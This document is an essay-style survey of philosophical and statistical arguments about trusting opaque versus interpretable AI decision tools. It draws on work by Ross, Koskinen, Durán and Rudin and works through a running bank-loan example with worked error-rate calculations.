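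His argument applies fully to a system that outputs only "approve", but it is weaker against a language model that writes out a proof for others to check.

The choice of comparison affects who has to be able to inspect the tool. If the tool is like a telescope, nobody has to, as long as someone has established the conditions in which it works. If it is like a simulation, somebody must understand the principles behind it. If it is like an expert, somebody must be able to assess its reasons. None of these views requires that person to be the loan officer.

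### Could an opaque tool earn an expert's standing?

Amber Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that the comparison with experts can show when it is right to use an opaque tool. Patients trust doctors because medical boards test and license them and take the licence away from those who fall short, not because patients can follow the doctors' reasoning. Ross infers that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a tool is trustworthy, and that other signs might do instead.

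Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions to limit when we may rely on opaque tools. She accepts an opaque tool for a serious purpose only if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the required scale, transparent models could not practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. Ross says these conditions would exclude many notorious tools already in use. They would probably also exclude the bank's opaque tool if an interpretable model can predict default almost as accurately.

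Replacing the medical board is the hard part. Ross suggests building several opaque models with different designs and training data and seeing whether they agree, which would provide the independence that Goldman's argument requires. She also points out that societies learned to trust licensing bodies over a long time, and tentatively suggests that a model's many passes through its training data might stand in for those years. This is unconvincing, because repeated passes through the same old loans give no information about how later loans turned out. More basically, no board can question an opaque model about its reasons the way doctors on a medical board can question a colleague about hers.

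Sometimes the patient needs the reasons too. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses an opaque system that recommends removing both of a cancer patient's breasts. If the system has done well in rigorous tests, her doctor may have good grounds for believing the recommendation is right. But he can't tell her why this treatment is more likely to succeed than the alternatives, and she has to weigh the treatment against the other things she cares about. Holm concludes that good test results are not enough to justify using an opaque system when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

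### Who answers for an opaque tool?

Inkeri Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) starts from the kind of dependence that Hardwig found in the physics paper. Many philosophers think that scientists who can't check one another's work must *trust* their colleagues, which is more than relying on them. A colleague who invents her data betrays that trust, whereas a microscope that fails can only disappoint the scientists who rely on it. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who designed it and understand it.

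Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this arrangement. If even the developers cannot fully grasp how a system works, no one can take full responsibility for it, and scientists who use it have nobody to trust. She describes a small printed patch that made image classifiers label any scene containing it as a toaster. To a human eye the patch is a jumble of colours, and the researchers who designed it could not completely explain why it worked. Computational reliabilism is the view that scientists may rely on an opaque process if it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen objects that this view leaves out the question of who is responsible.

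Uwe Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much of the person who takes responsibility. He thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He points out that parents are usually liable for the damage done by a three-year-old, whose brain is more complex than any existing AI. Koskinen accepts that researchers are not fully transparent to themselves either, so if responsibility required full understanding, no researcher could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's argument would give AI companies an excuse to avoid responsibility.

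The example of the child is weaker than it looks. A parent who pays for a broken window takes responsibility for the damage but does not vouch for the child's account of who broke it, and scientists need someone to vouch for an AI system's outputs. The point about researchers is much stronger, because they do vouch for their conclusions without fully knowing how they reached them. Koskinen could answer that researchers must still offer public reasons, which others can examine. Peters replies that those reasons may be rationalisations made up afterwards in good faith, and that post-hoc explanations can provide the same kind of reasons for a machine's outputs. If he is right, a developer can vouch for an opaque system, but the reliability of that assurance depends on how well the system has been tested.

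### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

The same comparison between human and artificial minds is part of a wider dispute about double standards. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that proposed regulations would require more transparency from AI than is necessary, and more than people demand of human decision-makers, whose minds are also opaque. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that there may be a double standard, but that it is appropriate. Ross, who reports both positions, thinks both sides chose the wrong comparison. People expect an ordinary decision-maker to give reasons that make sense to most others, but they often accept an expert's judgement without being able to follow her reasons.

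One reason to ask more of a machine than of a person, which does not depend on facts about minds, is that its errors can affect more people. A prejudiced loan officer misjudges her own applicants, while a tool with the same prejudice misjudges applicants at every branch in the same way. That is a reason to test the tool more thoroughly than the officer, but it supports looking inside the tool only if testing would miss the prejudice.

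Peters argues that people, unlike opaque models, can adjust their later behaviour to fit the reasons they have given. If an officer tells an applicant that she refused him because his debts exceed 40 per cent of his income, she may be wrong about her own motives, but she has committed herself to a rule. Her colleagues can hold her to it when the next applicant has the same debts. Giving a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model's decision does not change how the model will treat the next applicant. Peters adds that developers can narrow this gap by adjusting the model. But they can make its decisions fit the explanations only if they know which explanations applicants have received.

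## Is a good track record enough to justify belief in an opaque tool?

Computational reliabilism is the most developed argument for believing the outputs of opaque tools. Its central claim, which Schmidt and Blatt quote in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026), is that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process. Juan Durán developed the argument in his 2013 doctoral thesis on computer simulations, and he and Nico Formanek restated it in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Koskinen criticised it for leaving out responsibility.

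On the ordinary version of reliabilism, a belief can be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt point out that Durán and Formanek also want people to give explicit reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. At the bank, somebody would have to give reasons for thinking that the tool is usually right, but would not have to explain why a particular applicant will repay.

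Durán and Formanek named four sources of reasons to think a program is reliable. Developers can verify the program by comparing its solutions with known ones, and validate it by comparing its outputs with data from the world. They can test its robustness by checking whether a result depends on one poor simplification in the model. They can look at how well the same methods worked in earlier projects, and they can draw on expert judgement. Of these, validation comes closest to a track record.

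### From simulations to medicine

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the view to medicine. They imagine an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if the system is reliable, doctors are justified in believing that a dose it calculates is right.

They also argue that transparency would not solve the doctors' problem, because a post-hoc explanation comes from a second algorithm that the doctor understands no better than the first. This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to an interpretable model such as the loan tool, which prints the rule that produced its answer.

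Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They say that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later add it to the indicators of reliability and call it "necessary, although not sufficient". If transparency is necessary, a good track record can't be enough.

They are clearer that a justified belief in an algorithm's output does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both can believe the output and still disagree about the treatment.

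### Why accuracy is not the whole of reliability

Durán's latest account moves further from the idea that a record of correct answers is enough. In *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026), he says that reliability depends on what a system would usually do across an appropriate range of cases, not just on what it has done so far. He sorts the evidence for reliability into three groups. The first is technical performance, including accuracy and error rates. The second is scientific practice, which covers the expertise behind the system and whether it uses accepted concepts and theories. The third is social, and includes debate, testing and other researchers' attempts to replicate the results.

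Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they shuffled the labels and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's classification justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. The network used no theory of crime, and its accuracy came only from matching facial traits.

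He is right to reject the network, though the missing theory may not be the best reason. The photographs in the "criminal" group showed people who were wanted or convicted. The network's record was good, but even a perfect one would show only that it could pick out people whom the police and courts had already singled out, not that it could pick out people who commit crimes.

A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. A preprint of the same chapter, *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025), discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' judgement. (This shows disagreement, and the local doctors may sometimes have been the ones who were wrong.)

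Durán admits that he has no complete account of how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. This is a serious gap. If a loan tool is very accurate but has no connection to any theory of why people default, one assessor could call it reliable and another could refuse to, and the bank could not use computational reliabilism to decide which of them to believe.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

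In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies patients' moods. He argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy.

Relying on a convincing explanation can also do harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave some survivors of heart attacks drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of sudden death. The reasoning was easy to follow. But in a large trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

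But the comparison with drugs sets a high standard for opaque tools. A randomised trial revealed the problem with the heart drugs, whereas developers often test a predictive tool only on old records. A tool's accuracy can also vary between hospitals, while an aspirin tablet is the same in all of them. London himself wants to limit AI systems to the specific tasks for which they have been validated.

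In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether people should demand interpretability. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can establish whether a technical method delivers it. She also thinks that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. If so, they should ask for that directly, since there may be other ways to get it. A bank worried about discrimination, for example, could compare its tool's error rates for different groups without looking inside the tool.

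Krishnan's second argument is stronger than the first. "Interpretable" may be vague in general, but the officer knows exactly what she gains from seeing the income figure next to the refusal. The second argument, that she wants the figure only to catch mistakes, is harder to answer. A defender of inspectable tools has to show that testing alone would not catch the same mistakes, or would cost too much.

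### What a track record costs

Suppose a bank wants to be 95 per cent confident that a tool is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If the true error rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The bank needs this chance to fall below 5 per cent:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tool therefore has to get 299 randomly chosen cases right in a row. If it makes one mistake, the bank needs 473 cases in total. To show an error rate below 0.1 per cent, the tool has to get 2,995 cases right in a row.

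A good tool can easily fail such a test. A tool that is wrong once in 200 cases has half the error rate the bank allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting 299 cases in a row right.

Comparing two tools takes more cases when their accuracy is similar. Suppose that an opaque tool is right 92 per cent of the time and an inspectable one 88 per cent. The bank accepts a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference between tools that are equally good, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size if it is real. The usual approximation for the number of cases per tool is:

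*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12) / (0.92 − 0.88)² ≈ 880

The bank needs fewer cases if it gives both tools the same applications and they mostly make the same mistakes. If the opaque tool alone is right in 5 per cent of cases, and the inspectable tool alone in 1 per cent, about 290 shared cases are enough. Detecting a larger difference in accuracy, such as 95 versus 85 per cent, takes about 140 cases per tool.

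A bank choosing between an opaque tool and a less accurate inspectable one first has to know that the opaque tool really is more accurate. If it tests each tool on a separate set of 200 applications, and the opaque tool is right 92 per cent of the time and the inspectable one 88 per cent, it doesn't know this yet. Two equally accurate tools would show a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

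A bank with good records can easily collect 880 cases, but a hospital testing a tool for a rare disease might need decades.

### When the record stops being a guide

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Durán discusses a face-recognition system that works well on ordinary photographs until people start wearing masks during a pandemic. He thinks users should then suspend their belief that the system is reliable until the old conditions return or developers adapt it, much as people stop relying on their eyesight in fog.

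That is sensible advice if someone notices the fog. Everyone could see the masks, but a bank may not notice that a large employer has changed how it reports wages. Monitoring would eventually reveal the problem as defaults rose, but only after the bank had made the bad loans.

The tool might also have been right for a reason that would not always hold. One image classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the photographs, and a pneumonia model rated asthmatic patients low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively. Tests on similar cases would not expose either fault. Photographs of wolves on grass could expose the first, but someone has to think of such a test, which is much easier for a person who can see what the tool relies on.

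Another difficulty, raised by Humphreys, is that a single error can be so bad that people should stop calling a system reliable, however rarely it fails. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the 16-bit number the software tried to store it in. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

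Durán replies that a grave error of this kind shows that some indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that people should find out which. He gives the example of NarxCare, an American system that wrongly flagged a patient as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had checked that the system distinguished the patient from her pets. Durán recommends that doctors and researchers examine such outputs more closely. They could then confirm that the system is reliable in other cases.

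But in both of Durán's examples, people had to locate the error before they could decide how far to keep relying on the system. Investigators could trace the Ariane failure to one conversion in the code, and someone had to find out that NarxCare was counting pets' prescriptions. If the bank's tool gave only a "refuse" that turned out to be wrong, the bank would know that the tool had failed but not which other applicants it was likely to misjudge. Durán's defence of opaque tools therefore works best for tools that somebody can partly inspect.

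### Which cases count?

A tool can have a good overall record and still be useless for a small group. Suppose that 2 per cent of a bank's applicants are seasonal workers, and that the tool is no better than a coin toss for them. If it is right for 96 per cent of the other applicants, its overall accuracy is still about 95 per cent. The bank can test seasonal workers separately, but it would need 44,000 ordinary applications to collect 880 of them. It would also have to suspect that seasonal workers were worth testing separately.

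This leads to a general problem for reliabilism. Suppose the officer is assessing a self-employed woman of 60 who is applying at a rural branch. The tool may have one accuracy for all applicants, another for the self-employed and a third for that branch. Reliabilists need to say which of these determines whether the officer is justified in believing the tool's output about this applicant. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman asks what range of cases reliabilists should use to measure the reliability of machine-learning algorithms. One proposal includes possible cases as well as actual ones, while another uses a much smaller range.

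Measuring the tool's accuracy over a very wide range of earlier applicants hides differences that matter to this applicant, but a very narrow range leaves almost no evidence. If the bank finds 12 earlier applicants just like her and the tool was right about all of them, the true error rate for such people could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the range contains only her, the tool's accuracy is either 100 per cent or zero.

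A reliabilist can rightly reply that everyone who learns from past cases has this problem, including a doctor who relies on her experience. But seeing the grounds for a judgement can help. If the officer sees that the tool's answer depends only on income and debt, she has some reason to ignore the applicant's age and branch when she looks for similar cases. With the opaque tool, she has to guess which differences matter.

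### Answers that nobody ever checks

A tool has a track record only if someone has found out whether its answers were right. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that people can verify independently from those they cannot. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, and a win shows that a chess program's moves were good. But nobody can verify that a hiring tool chose the best candidate. Even if the person hired does well, a rejected candidate might have done better. Robbins also classes the output of generative AI as unverifiable, although people can check the factual claims in it.

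Robbins argues that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value, whether or not anyone can verify the tool's output. If a doctor can order a biopsy, she doesn't need to know why the tool classified a mole as cancerous. If nobody can verify the output, nobody can verify the explanation either. He compares post-hoc explanation to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. He allows that explanations can suggest hypotheses to researchers, such as an unexpected sign of skin cancer, but he recommends avoiding opaque models wherever people need interpretability.

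The biopsy example works less well when the tool says that a mole is harmless. A biopsy could reveal a missed cancer, but the doctor will probably not order one, so she may not discover the mistake until much later. The bank has the same problem with applicants it refuses.

The bank could get the missing evidence by lending to a random sample of the applicants whom the tool would reject and seeing how many repay. A hospital could order biopsies for a sample of the moles that the tool classifies as harmless. These checks are expensive, but they extend the track record to cases that would otherwise go unchecked. They would not help with the hiring tool, because the dispute there is about what makes a candidate good.

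### Who has to be reliable?

Computational reliabilism usually assesses the tool, but the person reading its output also has to form a belief from it. Schmidt and Blatt describe a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. So the same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. A police officer using the robot's radiation map, for instance, needs to know that it detects radiation only from solid objects.

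They also argue that the required level of reliability depends on what is at stake. Someone may know that her bank opens on Saturday if being wrong would only mean a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. Not all philosophers accept that stakes can affect knowledge in this way. One could instead say, with Durán and Jongsma, that the stakes change what she should do but not what she is justified in believing. Either way, she should check the opening hours before risking a disaster.

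Few users can assess a tool's reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent institutions to certify tools. The certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main elements, how they interact, and the problems its developers expect. This would restore some transparency for the certifiers, though not for every user.

Even a certified tool may not justify a decision about someone's life. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that reliability can justify believing an opaque output. They compare a neural network to an expert bird-watcher who recognises a species but can't say exactly how. But when the output helps to decide whether someone stays in prison or gets a loan, they think the people affected must be able to contest it and somebody must be accountable for it. A prisoner cannot, for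 example, explain extenuating circumstances to a model that calculates risk scores. Smart, James and colleagues propose adding human procedures around the model to make up for this.

Such procedures could work without anyone inspecting the model. A judge can hear new evidence and disregard the score. But even if the score is usually accurate, the prisoner will struggle to say what it left out unless he knows what went into it.

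### Authorising tools by how well people can verify them

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) combine many of these demands in a proposal for deciding when to allow an AI tool. The fallacy is to treat understanding a model's internal workings as the decisive condition for using it. Like Ross, they point out that societies license doctors without a theory of how each one thinks. They also cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model represented hazards internally and how well its outputs dealt with them. Finding the right information inside the model did not guarantee that anyone could make the model act on it.

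They would authorise a particular use of a tool, not the tool in general, and would assess six components of what they call Verification Coverage. The last column shows how these components apply to the opaque loan tool.

| Component | Question | What the bank might have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised use? | The share of applications that are of the approved kind |
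| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs, by proof, observation or institutional review? | Repayment records, including some for applicants the tool would refuse |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures and changes after release? | A statistically valid plan for tracking errors |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | The lender or manager who answers for the decisions |
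| Contestability | Can the people affected obtain reasons and appeal? | An appeal procedure, with its response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | Are there rules for restricting or withdrawing the tool? | The error rate at which the bank would stop, and who would decide |

Each component scores one if it is present and well enough documented, and zero otherwise. The lowest score decides, so the bank could not make up for a missing appeal procedure with excellent accuracy. This rule would be demanding in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the American regulator, the FDA, in which only 62 had documents containing a prospective study of how the device performed after release. They accept that their rule would block authorisation when such documentation is missing.

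Scoring each component as present or absent hides differences in degree. A bank that checked 50 loans and one that checked 5,000 might both score one for verifier strength, although only the second would have good evidence of a small error rate. The score would depend heavily on how much checking the assessors required.

The fifth component also makes the proposal less favourable to opaque tools than its title suggests. If applicants must be able to obtain reasons, a bank that can tell them only "refuse" fails the requirement, however good the tool's track record. The bank could add a post-hoc explanation, but if that explanation were unfaithful, an applicant who relied on it might spend her appeal disputing something that had no effect on the decision.

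## How much is it worth to be able to find an error?

If a bank chooses a less accurate tool because its staff can check the answers, the staff need to correct enough mistakes to make up the difference in accuracy. Simple arithmetic shows how good at checking they have to be.

Let *p* be the tool's accuracy. An officer keeps a share *a* of its right answers (the agreement rate) and replaces a share *r* of its wrong answers with right ones (the recovery rate). If she rejects a right answer, she ends up with a wrong one. The share of her final decisions that are right, *A*, is therefore:

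*A* = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

The first term covers the right answers she leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong answers she corrects. If she accepts everything, *a* is 1, *r* is 0 and *A* equals *p*. Checking beats plain acceptance only if *A* is greater than *p*. For an officer who rejects at least a few right answers, this means:

*r* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The left-hand side is how many times more likely she is to correct a wrong answer than to throw out a right one. The right-hand side is how many right answers the tool gives for every wrong one. That number is 4 for a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time, 11.5 at 92 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. So the better the tool, the better its checker has to be at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the tool is right 80 per cent of the time, an officer who corrects half of all wrong answers can throw out up to one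 right answer in eight before she loses more right answers than she gains. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit is about one in 200.

### 92 per cent against 88 per cent

Suppose an opaque tool judges 92 per cent of applicants correctly, and officers always accept its answer. An inspectable tool judges 88 per cent correctly. In a thousand applications, the opaque tool makes 80 mistakes and the inspectable one makes 120. To match the opaque tool's accuracy, officers using the inspectable one have to correct 40 of its mistakes, plus one more for every correct answer they reject.

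| Right answers kept | Right answers lost, out of 880 | Mistakes to correct, out of 120 | Recovery rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 33% |
| 98% | 18 | 58 | 48% |
| 95% | 44 | 84 | 70% |
| 91% | 79 | 119 | 99% |

If they keep less than about 91 per cent of the right answers, they cannot draw level even by correcting every mistake.

These recovery rates are high. An officer with a payslip can catch swapped digits, but some of the 120 mistakes will involve people whose figures were correct and who defaulted because they later fell ill, which she could not have predicted from anything on the screen. If half the mistakes are like this, inspection cannot raise the recovery rate above 50 per cent. That is barely enough for officers who keep 98 per cent of the right answers and too little for those who keep 95 per cent.

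However, officers probably won't accept every answer an opaque tool gives. If they keep 97 per cent of its right answers and correct 10 per cent of its wrong ones, final accuracy falls from 92 to 90 per cent. To match that, officers who keep 98 per cent of the inspectable tool's right answers now need to correct only 32 per cent of its mistakes.

The result therefore depends on how far *a* and *r* differ between the two tools, which only experiments can show. If both rates were the same for both tools, the opaque tool would finish ahead by 0.04 × (*a* − *r*), and the officers would have gained nothing from seeing the grounds. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz mention that an expert with an interpretable model could be more accurate than a stronger opaque model, but they are cautious about whether the experiments so far support this.

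The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A bank may lose thousands on a bad loan, but only some interest when it refuses a good customer. If officers catch mostly the expensive mistakes, checking can save the bank money even when it lowers the share of right decisions.

Checking also takes time, about 83 hours for a thousand applications at five minutes each. If officers keep 98 per cent of the inspectable tool's right answers and correct 60 per cent of its mistakes, they end up with 14 more right decisions than the opaque tool would give. Each extra right decision therefore takes nearly six hours of checking, which may be worthwhile for mortgages but hardly for €10 telephone contracts.

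### Repairing the tool

An officer who corrects one answer helps one applicant, but a repair to the tool can help many later ones.

Suppose a single fault, such as a line of code that reads some weekly wages as monthly ones, causes half of the inspectable tool's 120 mistakes per thousand cases. The bank fixes the fault after the first thousand cases, and officers otherwise accept every answer without checking. After *n* thousand cases, the inspectable tool has made 120 + 60(*n* − 1) mistakes and the opaque tool 80*n*. Both have made 240 mistakes after three thousand cases. After ten thousand, the inspectable tool has made 660 and the opaque tool 800.

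This depends heavily on the size of the fault and on how long the bank takes to find it. Unless the repair removes more than 40 mistakes per thousand cases, the inspectable tool never catches up. If the fault causes 40 per cent of the mistakes instead of half, the tool catches up only after six thousand cases. If the fault causes half the mistakes but the bank needs five thousand cases to find it, the tool catches up only after fifteen thousand cases in total.

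But the bank can look for a fault without checking every answer. A random sample of 50 judgements has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error caused by this fault, and checking the sample takes about four hours at five minutes per judgement. If the officer recognises only half of these errors, she needs about 100 judgements for the same chance of finding one. So the bank may gain more from inspecting a sample now and then than from having officers check every case.

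*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* describes how repairs of this kind helped Rudin's team predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets and records of cables from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, but the team made significant gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that simple models let the team talk to the power engineers, whose comments helped to find problems in the data.

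However, these repairs were mostly to the data, and corrected data can improve an opaque model too. A bank could use an inspectable model to find errors in its records, then train an opaque one on the corrected records. Rudin's team had no reason to do this, because the most accurate models they found were simple.

Developers can also improve an opaque tool without knowing what is wrong with it, by adding its known failures to the training data with the right answers and retraining it. If retraining after the first thousand cases removes just a quarter of the opaque tool's mistakes, both tools make 60 mistakes per thousand from then on, and the inspectable tool's total stays 40 mistakes higher.

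Retraining works better for some faults than for others. If the opaque tool misjudged the applicant whose digits the clerk swapped, retraining it on her case would teach it, falsely, that someone with an income of 2,300 and debt payments of 1,000 repaid her loan. Retraining may also fail to remove a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the condition of the patient's lungs. Training on more X-rays from the same hospital would probably strengthen the network's reliance on the word. Once researchers know about the word, they can remove it from the images.

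### Do inspectable tools have to be less accurate?

The arithmetic so far is based on an assumed gap of four percentage points. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as FICO's credit data.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found a model with three rules that had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

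- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences
- of any age, with more than three earlier offences.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it, so matching it does not show that three rules can match the best opaque model. Rudin also cites more direct evidence from studies in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

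Short models also require fewer entries, which leaves fewer chances for typing mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. A complex tool may therefore be less accurate in a courthouse than in tests on clean data.

CORELS makes the price of simplicity explicit. It looks for the list of rules that minimises:

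share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The user chooses λ, the accuracy she would give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one mistake per hundred cases. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, although CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take considerable effort and expertise to build. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods that explicitly look for small models took much longer to train, an "interpretability tax".

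### Many good models

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. If there are enough such models, at least one is likely to be simple.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a model from a simpler class is about as accurate as the best complex one. Roughly, suppose the best model is a wavy curve, and every curve within a certain distance of it predicts almost as well. If that distance is large enough, some of those curves will be much smoother.

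*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise helps to explain why there are so many good models. Of two loan applicants with identical records, one may repay and the other default, so some of the patterns a complex model learns from past applicants are due to chance. The model then does worse on new applicants, and the analyst has to restrict herself to simpler models. A larger share of these simpler models are nearly as good as the best of them.

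The difficulty is that "nearly" is vague. If the bank counts every model within four points of the best as good, the set may well contain a simple model, but that model could be the one that is right 88 per cent of the time. The argument gives the bank a reason to look for a better simple model but doesn't guarantee that there is one.

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, where chance affects the right answer. Chance does not affect whether a photograph contains a chair, for example. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language.

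Grote and Buchholz point out that nobody has proved that accuracy and interpretability conflict, whereas there is a mathematical proof that two common measures of fairness do. They think that looking closely at the task can often settle whether accuracy or interpretability matters more. For instance, the AI system AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and a simple decision tree could not replace it. Researchers can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment, so Grote and Buchholz conclude that accuracy clearly matters more there.

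Medical images are harder, because a doctor wants an accurate diagnosis but also needs to know when to distrust it. One attempt to provide both is a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of images it has learned from. Rudin describes a version that identifies birds, which might match a sparrow's throat to a typical throat of that species. It was about as accurate as the opaque networks her colleagues built it from. Grote and Buchholz report that a similar network for lumps in breast scans came close to the best accuracy available. But these networks learn their own measure of similarity, so a doctor can see that the network matched the edge of one lump to the edge of another and still not know why.

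### Recent comparisons

For ordinary tabular data, older comparisons mostly support Rudin's view. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven interpretable models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. The interpretable models were all additive, meaning that each adds up separate contributions from features such as income and age.

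Opaque models for tables have improved a great deal since then. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained mostly on artificial tables. Given a new table with some answers filled in, they can predict the rest without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprints a ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets by Elo rating, the system used for chess players. The best opaque model is rated 1,957, and a tuned explainable boosting machine, a leading additive model, is rated 1,254. On the usual Elo scale, a lead that size means winning about 98 comparisons in 100. In *TabArena* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, the top method led the same kind of additive model by only 277 points, though the two lists include different competitors.

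This counts against Rudin's 2025 statement that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they cannot. But an Elo rating reflects how often a method wins, and a bank needs to know by how much it wins.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, report accuracy on four collections of datasets. The explainable boosting machine was 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points behind the best opaque model. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, was about 6 to 11 points behind. They used at most 1,600 training cases per dataset, so a bank with a million records might find a different gap.

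These results are more favourable to the inspectable tool than the example of 92 and 88 per cent was. If we treat each average as the accuracy of a single tool, officers who keep 98 per cent of the additive model's right answers need to correct between about 17 and 30 per cent of its wrong ones to be as accurate as officers who always accept an opaque tool's answers. In the example they needed to correct 48 per cent.

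Eisenberg and colleagues narrowed the gap further, to between 0.3 and 1.6 points. Their method uses an opaque model to select past cases similar to the new one, then fits a short formula that makes the prediction. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, partly by making some of the work opaque again. The user can see how much each feature added to the score, but not how the features affected the choice of cases or the formula's weights. An officer who sees that age has a weight of zero therefore can't conclude that the applicant's age made no difference.

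A bank could instead keep the opaque tool and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin objects that if the explanation always matched the tool, the bank could use the explanation alone. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, she argues, it is wrong about a tenth of the tool's answers. It may also be hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged some explanations and found that certain established quality measures gave the damaged ones better scores.

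Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal is that organisations introducing opaque models should have to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, since it would make organisations measure the difference in accuracy but leave open what to do about it.

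### A "lethal prejudice"?

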